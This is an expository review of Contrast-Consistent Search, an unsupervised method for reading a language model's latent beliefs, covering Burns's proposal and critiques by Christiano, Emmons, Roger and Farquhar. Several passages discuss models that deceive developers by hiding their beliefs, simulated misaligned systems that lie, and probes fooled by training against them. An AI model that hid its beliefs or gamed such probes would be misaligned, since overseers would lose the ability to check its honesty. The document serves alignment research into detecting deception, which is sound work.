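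These reasons are most convincing for statements that people can judge, since a model trained on human writing benefits from representing human judgements. For statements beyond human knowledge, the essay adds a thought experiment in which someone prompts GPT-n with a list of very hard questions that it can answer and no human can, together with the correct answers, and then adds a new question of the same kind. Burns predicts that GPT-n would continue with a correct answer, because after a long run of correct answers a good predictor should predict another one.

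To do this, the model would have to infer that whoever wrote the text answers such questions correctly, and then work out the correct answer. The truth of a statement would then help it predict the next words, just as sentiment does. In practice nobody has the list of correct answers. Burns suggests that a prompt could instead make it plausible to the model that a truthful, superhuman author wrote the text. He also expects it to be much easier to get a model to compute whether a statement is true than to get it to output the result, and a probe needs only the computation.

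The thought experiment shows how a model could come to represent superhuman truths, but Burns did not think it settled the matter. A system can have superhuman knowledge that has no connection to language, as he thought was true of MuZero, a program that plays board games. GPT-n might similarly fail to connect what it knows to the sentence it is reading, a limit that the 2022 paper had already stated. He considered this a more serious problem than the unreliability of CCS, which he expected further experiments to reduce.

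### Separating belief from human opinion

Even if GPT-n represents truth, it will probably also represent what a human would say, because it learned by predicting human text. This is another form of the human simulator from the 2021 ELK report. People who think a statement is true usually think its negation is false, so human opinion follows the rule that CCS relies on about as well as truth does. Burns expected the published version of CCS to have this problem by default.

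His solution starts from the expectation that a model will contain only a few such "truth-like" features. For a random question, it may help a model to compute whether an answer is true and whether people would think it true, but it would rarely help to compute whether Bill Gates would think it true unless the prompt asked about him. Farquhar and colleagues later argued that a superhuman model would simulate many other agents and represent their knowledge in much the same way as its own.

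If there are only a few such features, researchers could list them all. They would run CCS to find the first, then search for another that also has a low loss but gives answers uncorrelated with the first, and continue until they found no more. Burns measured the remaining work of choosing the right feature in bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. He had in mind two to eight features, which would take one to three bits to choose among. He thought that even 1,024 features, or ten bits, would probably not be very different. On this view, a complete list of candidates could come close to solving the whole problem.

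The last step is to pick out the model's own belief from the list without using labels. For the simplest case, in which the list contains only human opinion and the model's belief, Burns describes a test that Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, had proposed. Because GPT-n knows more than people do, it should be able to answer some questions that they can't. On those questions, the feature for "what a human would say" should give a probability near 0.5, while the feature for the model's belief should give one near 0 or 1. This table uses invented numbers to show what the result might look like.

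| Question that no human can answer | Feature A: probability of "Yes" | Feature B: probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Question 2 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Question 3 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Feature A behaves like human opinion, and feature B behaves like the belief of a system that knows more. The researchers can see this without knowing the answer to any of the three questions.

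The CCS loss already measures the relevant difference, because its confidence term penalises probabilities near 0.5, so the test is to compare the losses of two candidates on a carefully chosen set of questions. This does not resolve the sign ambiguity, because a feature for "false" would give probabilities just as confident as feature B's. The rule about combined statements that Burns and his co-authors sketched in the 2022 paper might supply the one bit of information needed to settle the sign.

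A commenter named Ansh objected that a simulated human could be confident and wrong, especially when people have been deceived but believe they have all the relevant information, or when they have missed a subtle fact that the model picked up. The SmartVault with a fooled camera is one such case. On such a question, both features would correspond to confident answers, so the test could not separate them.

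Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion and leave out those on which people might be fooled. Ansh accepted that this version "might just work". But it needs the further assumption that a direction identified on questions where people are unsure still tracks the model's belief on questions where people are confidently wrong, which is where researchers would rely on it.

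Ansh also raised a worry that choosing better questions does not address. A model that deceives its developers might perform superhuman tasks during training and afterwards produce only activations that match what a human would believe, leaving no separate belief to find. The essay excludes this case by assuming that GPT-n does not actively try to hide its representations. Ansh called the scenario fairly close to a worst case, but thought it meant developers would also need some check during training.

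Burns also considered a harder case, in which GPT-n represents "what a misaligned AI system would say" alongside its own belief. The misaligned system could be confident on every question, so confidence would not distinguish the two. If researchers found both features but didn't know which was which, they would still know that the misaligned system lies exactly when the features disagree. If lying is deliberate, the simulation of the misaligned system should contain some information about when it is about to lie, and there is less reason for the simulation of the honest one to contain it. The researchers could therefore try to predict the disagreements from each set of representations. The set that predicts them better would belong to the misaligned system.

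This test relies on the untested assumption that a simulated liar keeps track of its lies. It also works only if a misaligned system does not take the test into account, which Burns thought likely because GPT-n would have developed the feature for its own purposes. He called these ideas a very rough sketch and expected some of his hypotheses to be wrong. He aimed to show that properties other than human labels could narrow the choice, and the proposal does that for the simplest case.

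Another commenter doubted that a method built on incidental properties of neural networks would be robust enough to optimise against. A model trained to score well on a CCS probe might learn to satisfy the probe without becoming honest. The commenter still thought the probe could be a useful check on other techniques, as long as nobody trained too hard against it.

### Paul Christiano's reply

Christiano, who had posed the ELK problem with his co-authors a year earlier, wrote a long comment on the essay. He mostly agreed with it and was very excited about further work. He especially liked the idea of studying methods for which the line between human and superhuman ability doesn't matter. His main reservation about this idea was that the line may still matter for language models, because they learn from text written at a human level. He wanted to know whether such methods would work on systems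 that never learned from true sentences, such as programs that play Go. Burns replied that he was already working on such questions.

Christiano's main disagreement was about the role of labels. Burns had written that people wrongly assumed unsupervised methods to be impossible. Christiano thought the core question was how simply a model represents truth. In his view, unsupervised methods mostly work when that representation is simple enough, and supervised methods work under nearly the same condition. If truth is a direction in activation space, a probe that reports it is much simpler than one that predicts what would look true to a person. Supervised training that favors simple probes should then also find the one that reports truth. If the representation is complicated, both approaches are likely to fail.

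He did see a use for methods without labels, mainly as a check. A method should be more likely to work if it also uses whatever labels exist. But if it succeeds only with the labels, that suggests it has fitted the labelled cases and may fail elsewhere. He was unsure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels or do the reverse. Burns doubted that researchers would learn much from finding that a probe trained on labels was also consistent in ways people can check.

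Beyond finding simple directions, Burns wanted to collect enough properties of truth that only one feature could satisfy all of them, and he didn't expect human oversight to help much with that. He said he was arguing less against Christiano's thinking on ELK at the time than against approaches that depend heavily on human feedback, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

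The two were closer on how likely it was that truth would take a simple form. Christiano said he had a much less clear picture of why a model should represent claims simply when it understands things that humans don't. The essay's thought experiment did not fully convince him, but he thought there was a better than even chance that reporting the truth would remain the simpler option, at least for some time past human level. He considered testing this a key priority for alignment. Burns gave his hypothesis a probability of about 75% to 80%, but most of that came from the allowance that researchers might have to adjust the model's prompts or training first. Neither was confident that a probe would work on an unmodified superhuman model.

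They differed more on what the 2022 experiments had shown. Christiano found it unsurprising that CCS could compete with zero-shot answers. A model that is about to output an answer should have cleanly represented features that closely resemble that answer, and a probe could read those. He concluded that only the improvement over zero-shot was informative, and he summarised it as about half of the gap between zero-shot and the supervised probe. The averages that Burns and colleagues reported give a smaller share:

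- From uncalibrated zero-shot, CCS gained 71.2 − 62.8 = 8.4 points out of a possible 83.7 − 62.8 = 20.9, or 40%.
- From calibrated zero-shot, it gained 71.2 − 67.2 = 4.0 points out of a possible 83.7 − 67.2 = 16.5, or 24%.

The same calculation for each model shows where "about half" holds.

| Model | Share of the gap closed, from zero-shot | Share of the gap closed, from calibrated zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
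| RoBERTa | 10% | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 34% | 26% |
| T5 | 55% | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 41% | 18% |
| From the five-model averages | 40% | 24% |

CCS closed about half of the gap or more on DeBERTa and T5 when measured from uncalibrated zero-shot, but only on T5 when measured from calibrated zero-shot. The calibrated comparison is the fairer test of whether CCS found something missing from the outputs, because the gains from calibration come from the output scores.

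Christiano was also cautious about interpreting the rest of the gap. A supervised probe learns from its labels what the task is, for example which reviews count as positive, so its accuracy may overstate what the model "knew" without help. Recovering only part of the gap is therefore not necessarily a failure. But the probe is linear, so it would miss anything the model represents in a more complicated way. For these reasons, he thought it hard to say how far CCS fell short. He also thought the size of the effect mattered for more than practical reasons, because a small effect is weaker evidence for the underlying hypothesis.

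Burns agreed that a model should contain features resembling its next output. He was surprised that a method could find them without labels, since he would have expected to need a supervised probe. In the essay he had compared the result to a kind of mind reading, and his public summary of the paper illustrated this with the example of recording a person's brain activity while they hear true and false statements, then sorting the statements by truth using only the unlabelled recordings. Before the experiments, he had not been sure that anyone could do this for a language model better than chance. He accepted that the paper offered little evidence about whether future models would represent truth linearly, but added that CCS does not strictly need them to. In preliminary tests, a small neural network in place of the linear probe had performed similarly, though less reliably.

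### Who took up the idea

Enthusiasm spread quickly among alignment researchers, although much of the evidence is second-hand. About a year after Burns's essay was posted, a reviewer wrote beneath it that OpenAI's alignment team had been very excited about the paper, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, had called it "Very Dignified Work!" The reviewer had expected such a simple method to fail, and credited CCS with a lasting change of mind about the value of trying the simplest thing first.

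At least some readers found the argument about future systems more persuasive than the accuracy figures. One blogger who reviewed the December 2022 preprint wrote that a solution to ELK would dwarf every earlier achievement in AI safety, because developers could then simply check whether a system was planning to kill them. The same blogger soon wrote a second post that called an improvement of four points underwhelming. A commenter on the essay was "quite heartened" by its section on superhuman models. Another had trouble understanding what the experiment had done, but found the broader intuitions promising and thought they hardly depended on it.

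The forum that hosts Burns's essay lists 29 posts and comments that link to it, including a few cross-posts, dated between December 2022 and April 2024. Of these, 19 date from before the end of April 2023, so most of the discussion fell within the first five months. Links show attention but not necessarily agreement, since some of the listed posts are critical. The conference ICLR accepted the paper by Burns and colleagues as a poster for its 2023 meeting, so the method also reached machine learning researchers outside the alignment field.

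Other researchers began to extend the method almost at once. *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, a request for comments, appeared on 25 January 2023. Walter Laurito's forum profile lists it among his posts, along with a theoretical piece from 23 February on searching for a model's concepts by their "shape", which widened the aim from truth to concepts in general. Laurito was later first author of the software package CCS-Lib. Its 17 authors include Fabien Roger, who had published one of the first careful reassessments of CCS.

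EleutherAI set up a project on eliciting latent knowledge. Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen, who co-wrote CCS-Lib, made an early improvement to CCS on autoregressive models. Bashkansky and colleagues replicated it in a paper for a 2023 workshop on generative AI.

Several smaller projects examined individual parts of the method. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with one they called Midpoint-Displacement, which has an adjustable setting. At one value it produced a probe with very similar weights to those of CCS, and at a better value the probe appeared to be more accurate than CCS. In August 2023, Angsten and Hays reported in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that CCS and similar methods did worse when one of the two answers was right more often than the other.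 The original experiments had used balanced labels. This matters for the hopeful case because people can't balance a set of questions without knowing the answers.

The Google DeepMind team of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who wrote the best-known critique of CCS, also began as supporters. They wanted to use CCS as part of a deception detector, which would compare what a model knows with what it claims. They first planned to apply it to models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its actions. They wanted to see how coherent beliefs develop as a model becomes more like an agent. They spent a lot of time trying to make CCS work well enough, but ran into problems before they got to those models.

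The forum curator who featured that team's critical post recalled that people had often described CCS as one of the biggest advances of recent years in prosaic alignment, the study of how to align AI systems built with roughly current methods. The curator also knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction within the previous year or two. This is one well-connected person's impression, not a count, and it doesn't show how many of them went on to do the research, but it fits the variety of projects that appeared in 2023.

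Burns returned to the problem in 2025 with Wen, Ankner and colleagues in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, and Schouten and Bloem were still reworking the CCS objective that November. But doubts about the early reception had begun by March 2023, when Roger called the research direction interesting and promising but added that people "often got a bit carried away" with the rough conclusions they had drawn from the experiments.

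### Why it spread

Scott Emmons, who had written an early critique of CCS, later gave three speculative reasons why it "went viral" in a comment under Burns's essay. The first is timing, because CCS appeared about a year after the ELK report, when the problem was still new and exciting to many researchers. CCS came with working code and measured results on a problem that until then had been mostly theoretical.

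The second reason is that CCS belonged to a popular kind of research. Emmons classed it as interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. This was arguably the leading direction in alignment at the time, and both the AI company Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research had invested heavily in it. Another commenter objected that a CCS probe sorts statements into true and false without giving people any further understanding of the model, and preferred the label "model internals research". The objection is reasonable, but people interested in what happens inside models had reason to notice CCS under either name.

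The third reason is that CCS turned a property of truth into a short mathematical expression that was easy to explain. Emmons thought that people wanted CCS to work, and that the formula especially appealed to a community that had long been interested in human rationality and would have liked its ideas about clear thinking to help with alignment too.

Other recollections support this last explanation. When Emmons discussed CCS with other researchers in early 2023, they repeatedly told him that it worked by searching for a logically consistent direction, and almost nobody mentioned the contrast pairs. Another reader remembered that the loss function had "some mystique" and that most of their hope came from the idea that building properties of truth into the loss would give a robust measure of what a model represented as true.

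## The claim that contrast pairs, not the consistency loss, do the work

Early critics doubted that logical consistency explained the accuracy of CCS. In May 2023, Emmons argued that most of the accuracy came from the contrast pairs and that good accuracy did not require the new loss. Emmons ran no new experiments, relying instead on the small gap that Burns and colleagues had reported between CCS and PCA on the same contrast pairs.

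Two months earlier, Roger had tested how special the direction CCS finds is, and Burns had replied to him point by point. Roger's experiments suggest that truth is easy to find once the contrast pairs have been built. Their implications for CCS itself are more disputed.

### How close PCA comes

Emmons wrote that PCA reaches 97% of CCS's accuracy, and bimodal salience search, the other clustering method, reaches 98%. These percentages are ratios of accuracies (69.2 / 71.2 and 69.8 / 71.2). Burns and colleagues give a second set of results for the same setting, without a prefix, in an appendix on the misleading prefix. PCA averages 70.1% in that set instead of 69.2%, and they do not explain the difference. The table shows both sets, in per cent.

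| Model | CCS | PCA, main text | PCA, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 69.2 | 70.1 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 77.6 | 58.9 | 65.3 |

CCS beat PCA on four of the five models in both versions, but its average lead was only 2.0 or 1.1 points, depending on the version. The two PCA averages differ by 0.9 points, so the lead is not much larger than the unexplained variation in the baseline. CCS did far better than PCA on T0, but bimodal salience search, which also doesn't use the CCS loss, scored 76.7% on that model in the main text and 79.0% in the appendix. The T0 result is therefore stronger evidence that PCA is unreliable than that the loss helps.

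A ratio of raw accuracies makes the methods look closer than they are, because guessing already gives 50%. PCA's main result is 19.2 points above chance and CCS's is 21.2, a ratio of 91%. Christiano had argued that only the improvement over zero-shot was informative. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy was 67.2%, so CCS gains 4.0 points and PCA gains 2.0, or 2.9 with the appendix figure. By Christiano's standard, the CCS loss accounts for between a quarter and a half of the informative part of the result.

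Emmons suggested that even this remaining gap might be unrelated to consistency. A CCS probe has a learnable constant b, while PCA always divides the questions at zero, so giving PCA a better threshold might close the gap. This explanation does not work as stated, because the constant cancels when CCS compares p⁺ with p⁻. The constant could only matter indirectly, by changing which weights the training finds.

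### Why subtracting within pairs helps

The earlier example of four statements about cats and arithmetic shows what the pairs contribute. The true and false statements about cats had activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and those about arithmetic had (5, 4) and (4, 5). PCA on these four points finds the direction that separates cats from arithmetic, because topic accounts for most of the variation.

Now suppose we subtract the second activation in each pair from the first. For both pairs, the difference is (1, −1) if the true statement comes first and (−1, 1) if the false one does. The topic cancels out, so all the remaining variation lies along the truth direction. PCA then finds this direction, as would almost any clustering method.

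The pairs also carry information that a plain collection of statements lacks, because the researcher knows that exactly one statement in each pair is true. This is less information than a label provides, but it rules out most of the features that an unsupervised method could find instead of truth.

The idea has a precedent in work on word vectors. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and used PCA on the differences to find a direction for gender. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but note that their pairs need no labels. Emmons thought machine learning researchers tend to undervalue contributions like contrast pairs compared with new loss functions, and would have started any follow-up work with PCA on the pairs.

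### Why PCA resembles the CCS loss

PCA and CCS look for similar things. Write u for the weighted sum that a probe computes for the "Yes" text, and v for the one it computes for the "No" text:

u = w · ã(x⁺) and v = w · ã(x⁻)

When the constant b is zero, the two probabilities add up to one if and only if u + v = 0, so the consistency term favours directions along which this sum is close to zero. The confidence term is small when one of the two scores is far below zero. If the scores are also opposite, the other is far above zero, so the whole loss favours a sum near zero and a large difference between the scores.

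PCA chooses the direction along which the difference u − v varies most, for weights of a fixed length. Nora Belrose showed Emmons how to break this quantity down. Normalisation sets the average of u and the average of v to zero, so:

Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv]

Here E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms on the right grow as the scores move away from zero, which the confidence term rewards. The last term grows when u and v have opposite signs, which the consistency term rewards. The table compares four possible pairs of scores, using the original CCS loss.

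| u | v | Difference | Sum | p⁺ | p⁻ | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.55 |

Both methods favour scores of 3 and −3 for the two answers in a pair, and neither favours 0.1 and −0.1 or 3 and 3. PCA ranks 8 and 2 as highly as 3 and −3 because both pairs differ by 6, but CCS penalises 8 and 2 heavily because the probe rates both answers as true.

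Two later papers support this account. Fry and colleagues built their alternative loss from the sums and differences of the paired activations, and at one setting it produced nearly the same weights as CCS. Schouten and Bloem measured how closely CCS probes for the IMDB reviews align with the top principal components of the activations. Probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component, where 1 means the same direction. Probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no overlap with the first few components, and probes trained with the full CCS loss fell in between.

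Emmons's comparison is good evidence that most of the accuracy doesn't depend on the particular formula in the CCS loss. It is weaker evidence that consistency plays no part, because PCA on paired differences also rewards opposite scores. Belrose's equation shows that Farquhar and colleagues overstate the case when they write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely. Belrose later developed the decomposition into a new method, VINC-S.

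### Where consistency makes a difference

The best evidence for the consistency loss comes from cases where truth is not the feature that varies most. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from Llama-2-7b at the full stop after each answer, PCA failed on three of nine datasets, including the Amazon reviews.

They also tested a method that looks for directions along which the paired sums vary much less than the activations. This reduces to the last term of Belrose's equation, −2E[uv], so the method drops the two terms that reward large scores regardless of sign. The table gives percentage accuracy at the full stop.

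| Dataset | CCS, median of 30 runs | PCA on differences | Last term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical comparisons | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Locations of cities | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 93 |

On these datasets, opposite scores indicated truth far better than a large difference did. Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably failed because it picked a direction with high variance overall. On the other six datasets, PCA was at most about seven points below the CCS median. At the answer token, its largest shortfall on any dataset was nine points.

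Emmons's conclusion therefore holds best at the answer token, where Burns and colleagues usually took their activations and where truth is often the first component. Elsewhere, a method may need to check for consistency more directly. This does not weaken the case for contrast pairs, since all three methods in the table depend on them.

### Agreement between methods

Farquhar and colleagues asked whether CCS and PCA give the same answers, not just equally accurate ones. They tested T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. For each combination of model and dataset, they counted how often the two methods agreed and compared this with the agreement rate expected from two independent methods of the same accuracy.

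If the methods have accuracies a and b, independence implies that they agree on this share of the questions:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with their accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons and as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little.

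The result shows that CCS and PCA share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent, but this is weak evidence that they rely on the same features. Both methods use the same activations, and some questions are harder for the model than others, so even methods that rely on different features would probably share some mistakes. A more informative test would compare the agreement between CCS and PCA with that between CCS and a supervised probe.

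The researchers also tried k-means, which sorts the paired differences into two clusters by distance and does not model probability or negation. On ordinary prompts, k-means and PCA matched or outperformed CCS across the layers of Chinchilla. At the layer they used for most experiments, the results of k-means and PCA also varied less between random seeds than those of CCS.

CCS looks less stable partly because of how its results are reported. "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" trains it from 50 random starting points and shows every run, whereas the 2022 experiments kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. Still, k-means reached similar accuracy without that selection step, which strongly supports the view that the contrast pairs matter more than the loss. The paper also proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss, and it tests CCS on text with deliberately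 added distractions.

### Probes without training

If contrast pairs make truth easy to find, even a very crude method should find it. Roger tested this by measuring the accuracy of untrained CCS probes with random weights.

As in the test of a shared probe, the experiments covered UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets that a supervised probe handles well. Roger repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. On some easy datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy. Roger argued that future work should compare its results with random probes as well as with guessing, and Farquhar and colleagues later did so.

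Part of this number comes from the scoring rule, which uses the test labels to choose whichever reading of a probe's two groups scores higher. This lifts even random guessing above 50%. On 400 test questions, the accuracy of random guesses has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √400 = 2.5 points. Its average distance from 50% is about 0.8 times that, or 2 points, so guessing would score about 52% on average after the better reading is chosen. On COPA's 200 test questions, it would score about 53%.

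A score of 75% is far above this, so the random probes must pick up real information. A random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. If truth accounts for much of the variation between paired texts, even a slight overlap is enough to classify many questions correctly. But the overlap is as likely to point towards false as towards true. Using labels to choose the better reading corrects the probes that point the wrong way, but adds no new information about individual questions. Without that choice, half of the probes would score well above 50% and half well below it, for an average of 50%.

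A simplified model shows how prominent truth would have to be. Suppose each paired difference is a fixed step along the truth direction, forwards or backwards, plus random noise spread evenly over many other directions. Let T be the variance that comes from the step and N the total variance of the noise. Random probes then have an average accuracy, after choosing the better reading, of:

½ + (1/π) arctan √(T/N)

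If truth accounts for half of all the variation, T/N is 1 and the average is 75%. If it accounts for a tenth, T/N is 1/9 and the average is 60%. Real activations are more complicated, but the model shows why random probes and PCA tend to do well in the same cases, since both depend on truth being a large part of what differs within the pairs.

In reply, Burns agreed that papers should report this baseline and took the high scores as further evidence that accurate directions can be quite prominent. He doubted that most models and datasets would show the same effect, because UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions and sentiment is an easy task. He also recalled that random probes had scored close to guessing when he tested them earlier in one narrow setting.

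Roger had written that CCS beats random probes, "but not by a huge margin". Burns objected that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%, a fivefold reduction. He is right, and Roger also reported that CCS did better than lucky random probes could explain. But the criticism of the baseline still holds, because where random probes reach 75%, an accuracy of 80% is weak evidence for CCS, even though it is 30 points above guessing.

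### How much the labels helped

Choosing the reading with test labels also affects how we should interpret CCS's own scores. The choice provides one bit for each test set, and the value of that bit depends on the probe's accuracy. If a probe divides the questions correctly 90% of the time, a majority vote over five labelled questions would find the right reading 99% of the time. At 55% accuracy, the vote would be right only 59% of the time.

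The rule therefore does little to inflate CCS's strong results, since a handful of labels would be enough to settle the sign. It does raise results that are close to 50%. For example, a probe that is right on 45% of the questions scores 55%. Direct questioning gets no such increase, because a model's answer already shows which option it favours. This difference may account for some of CCS's lead over zero-shot accuracy on the hardest datasets, but the published averages do not show how much.

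Labels were also used to balance the datasets, which the normalisation requires, and Angsten and Hays showed how even partial imbalance can cause errors. Suppose "Yes" is right for 80% of the questions, and the truth component of the paired difference is usually +2 for those and −2 for the rest. The average is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting the group means turns +2 into 0.8 and −2 into −3.2. If "Yes" is right but the model represents this more weakly, with a difference of only +1, the result is −0.2 and the method outputs "No".

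In Angsten and Hays's experiments, CCS became considerably worse once the balance between the two answers reached about 20 to 80 on the IMDB reviews and about 10 to 90 on the inference dataset RTE. CCS therefore tolerates moderate imbalance, but they also give an example where the imbalance would be severe. If we ask whether an AI system's plan would be catastrophic, the answer should nearly always be "No". PCA on the same pairs has the same weakness, because the error arises before either method begins its search.

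### Twenty perpendicular probes

Roger also tested whether the direction CCS finds is the only good one. In recursive CCS, an idea of Belrose's, the researcher trains one probe as usual and then trains more, each with a direction that must be perpendicular to those of all earlier probes. Later probes therefore cannot use the same weighted sums of the activations as earlier ones.

Roger repeated this 20 times. With probes trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where removing the first CCS direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

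Roger saw this as a problem for Burns's plan to pick the model's own belief from a short list of truth-like features. Burns had hoped to do this with one to three bits of information. Choosing one of 20 candidates takes about 4.3 bits, but combinations of good directions were often good too, so Roger estimated that at least 20 bits would be necessary, enough to choose among about a million candidates.

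In another experiment, Roger used labels to compute the average activations of the true and false statements, then removed the direction between the two averages. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. That single direction therefore contained everything a linear probe could use, and CCS had not found it.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) for every true statement and (−1, −1) for every false one. A probe that uses only the first number and a probe that uses only the second are both always right, although their directions are perpendicular. Removing the first number leaves the second intact. The line between the average true activation and the average false one runs along (1, 1), and removing that direction moves every activation to (0, 0).

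Burns replied that he and his co-authors had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He cared about how many functionally different features there are, and he would count 20 probes as one feature if they sorted the questions into nearly the same two groups. Many different planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, and he thought this was the most likely explanation of Roger's result.

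Simple arithmetic supports him. Two probes that are each right on 91% of the questions can disagree on at most 18% of them, because one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree. The 20 probes therefore gave largely the same answers on the test questions, although Roger did not measure the exact agreement. The estimate of 20 bits does not hold, because a count of perpendicular directions is not a count of features.

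But a narrower version of the criticism still holds. The probes may agree on questions like those in the datasets but differ on unfamiliar ones. The plan in Burns's essay depends on questions that nobody can answer, and agreement on film reviews is little evidence of agreement on those. The direct translator and the human simulator in the 2021 ELK report could likewise agree on questions people can answer and differ on the rest.

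Burns also read the removal experiment as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature. He suggested sorting statements by CCS's predictions, taking the difference between the averages of the two groups, and checking whether this gave a better direction without labels. A commenter then showed that the experiment could not support his reading by generating artificial data in which two independent features each predicted the label. Removing the difference between the averages again left no linear classifier with decent accuracy.

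Roger agreed that this was not specific to neural networks, but noted that it is not true of all data, because outliers can shift an average without affecting most of the points. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model has one truth-like feature or several. It does show that CCS is a poor tool for erasing information from a model. Burns agreed, and thought supervised probes were probably unsuitable too.

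One of Roger's results was more favourable to CCS. On the datasets where it was accurate, ten runs from different starting points found roughly the same direction. Roger described a cosine similarity of 0.4 as already quite large in spaces with 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.02 in 4,096.

### Loss on new questions

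Roger next asked whether CCS probes give consistent and confident probabilities on questions outside their training set. The benchmark was the loss of 0.20 that a constant guess of 0.4 gets. It follows from the CCS loss of a probe that gives every text the same probability p:

L(p) = (p + p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1

The derivative, 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2.

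Roger thought test losses exceeded this benchmark because the probes had severely overfitted. They learned to be very confident on the training questions and stayed confident on new ones. Training included a mild penalty on large weights, and removing it made the test loss much worse but reduced accuracy only somewhat. Roger therefore recommended more data or a stronger penalty for anyone who wants features that behave like truth, and Burns called this a useful finding.

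Burns accepted that the paper's histogram should have been marked as showing training data, as it is in the current version. But he did not think the distinction between training and test questions was essential, because the method needs no labels and researchers could always include the difficult questions in the training set. He regarded CCS as a clustering method and cared mainly about whether its clusters were accurate.

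This is a fair defence of the accuracy figures, but it gives up much of the original motivation for CCS. If CCS is a clustering method, its success does not show that it found something that obeys the laws of probability. The essay's test for a model's own belief also compares the losses of two candidate features, and that comparison means little if a probe can reach a low loss just by training on the test questions. Roger's criticism therefore still applies where the plan relies on the loss itself.

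### The last tokens and the released code

GPT-J gave the least stable results. Roger added distracting suffixes because a truth feature should still be detectable a few tokens after the answer. Adding a full stop made no difference, but adding a phrase such as "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS perform much worse on GPT-J's last layer. A supervised probe on the same activations was unaffected. None of these suffixes affected UnifiedQA.

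The supervised result shows that a linear probe could still extract the information from the last layer. CCS missed it, perhaps because other features had become more prominent there. Burns called the results helpful and wanted more research on autoregressive models, so this criticism stands.

The released code also had bugs. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list that Roger linked to, covers two versions. In the public repository, the linear probe lacked its sigmoid and the training loop had an indentation error, which has since been fixed. Roger used the other version, a zip file, and described it as the code behind the paper's experiments. For GPT-J, that version added a space and an end-of-text marker where it should have added nothing. Because GPT-J is so sensitive to its last tokens, this could have affected its published score of 61.7%, but the list gives no estimate of the effect.

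Another problem on the list is that the code normalised the activations before separating training from test questions. This lets test questions influence the averages without revealing their labels. Roger reproduced the basic pattern of results with corrected code, so the bugs do not explain CCS's accuracy.

Roger advised researchers who wanted clean results to use CCS on UnifiedQA and avoid GPT models. Burns mostly agreed, but recommended also studying models without instruction training, such as T5, because that training might affect the results. However, avoiding GPT models would exclude GPT-J, the tested model most like the ones Roger cared about.

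## The claim that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent

Emmons had argued that the consistency loss adds little accuracy. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues went further and argued that minimizing the loss gives no reason to expect a probe that detects knowledge. They proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. They also added distracting features to the texts and found that CCS, PCA and k-means often detected these features instead of the right answers.

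### Any yes-or-no property can reach zero loss

Take any property of a question that is either present or absent, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Write h = 1 if the property is present and h = 0 if it is absent. Theorem 1 concerns a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability h and the "No" text the probability 1 − h. Putting these values into the CCS loss gives:

consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

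confidence term = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe's answer to the question is:

P(Yes) = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe therefore has a perfect loss, and its answers depend only on the number of letters. A real CCS probe ends in a sigmoid, which never outputs exactly 0 or 1 but can come arbitrarily close to them.

The proof is short because the loss is computed separately for each contrast pair. It depends only on whether the two probabilities are opposite and confident, not on what the question means. The loss would be just as low for a probe that responded to "Are cats mammals?" with the right answer to a different question, such as whether Tony Abbott is the prime minister of Australia. Filan (2024) gave this example in an interview with Varma, one of Farquhar's co-authors, on the AI research podcast AXRP.

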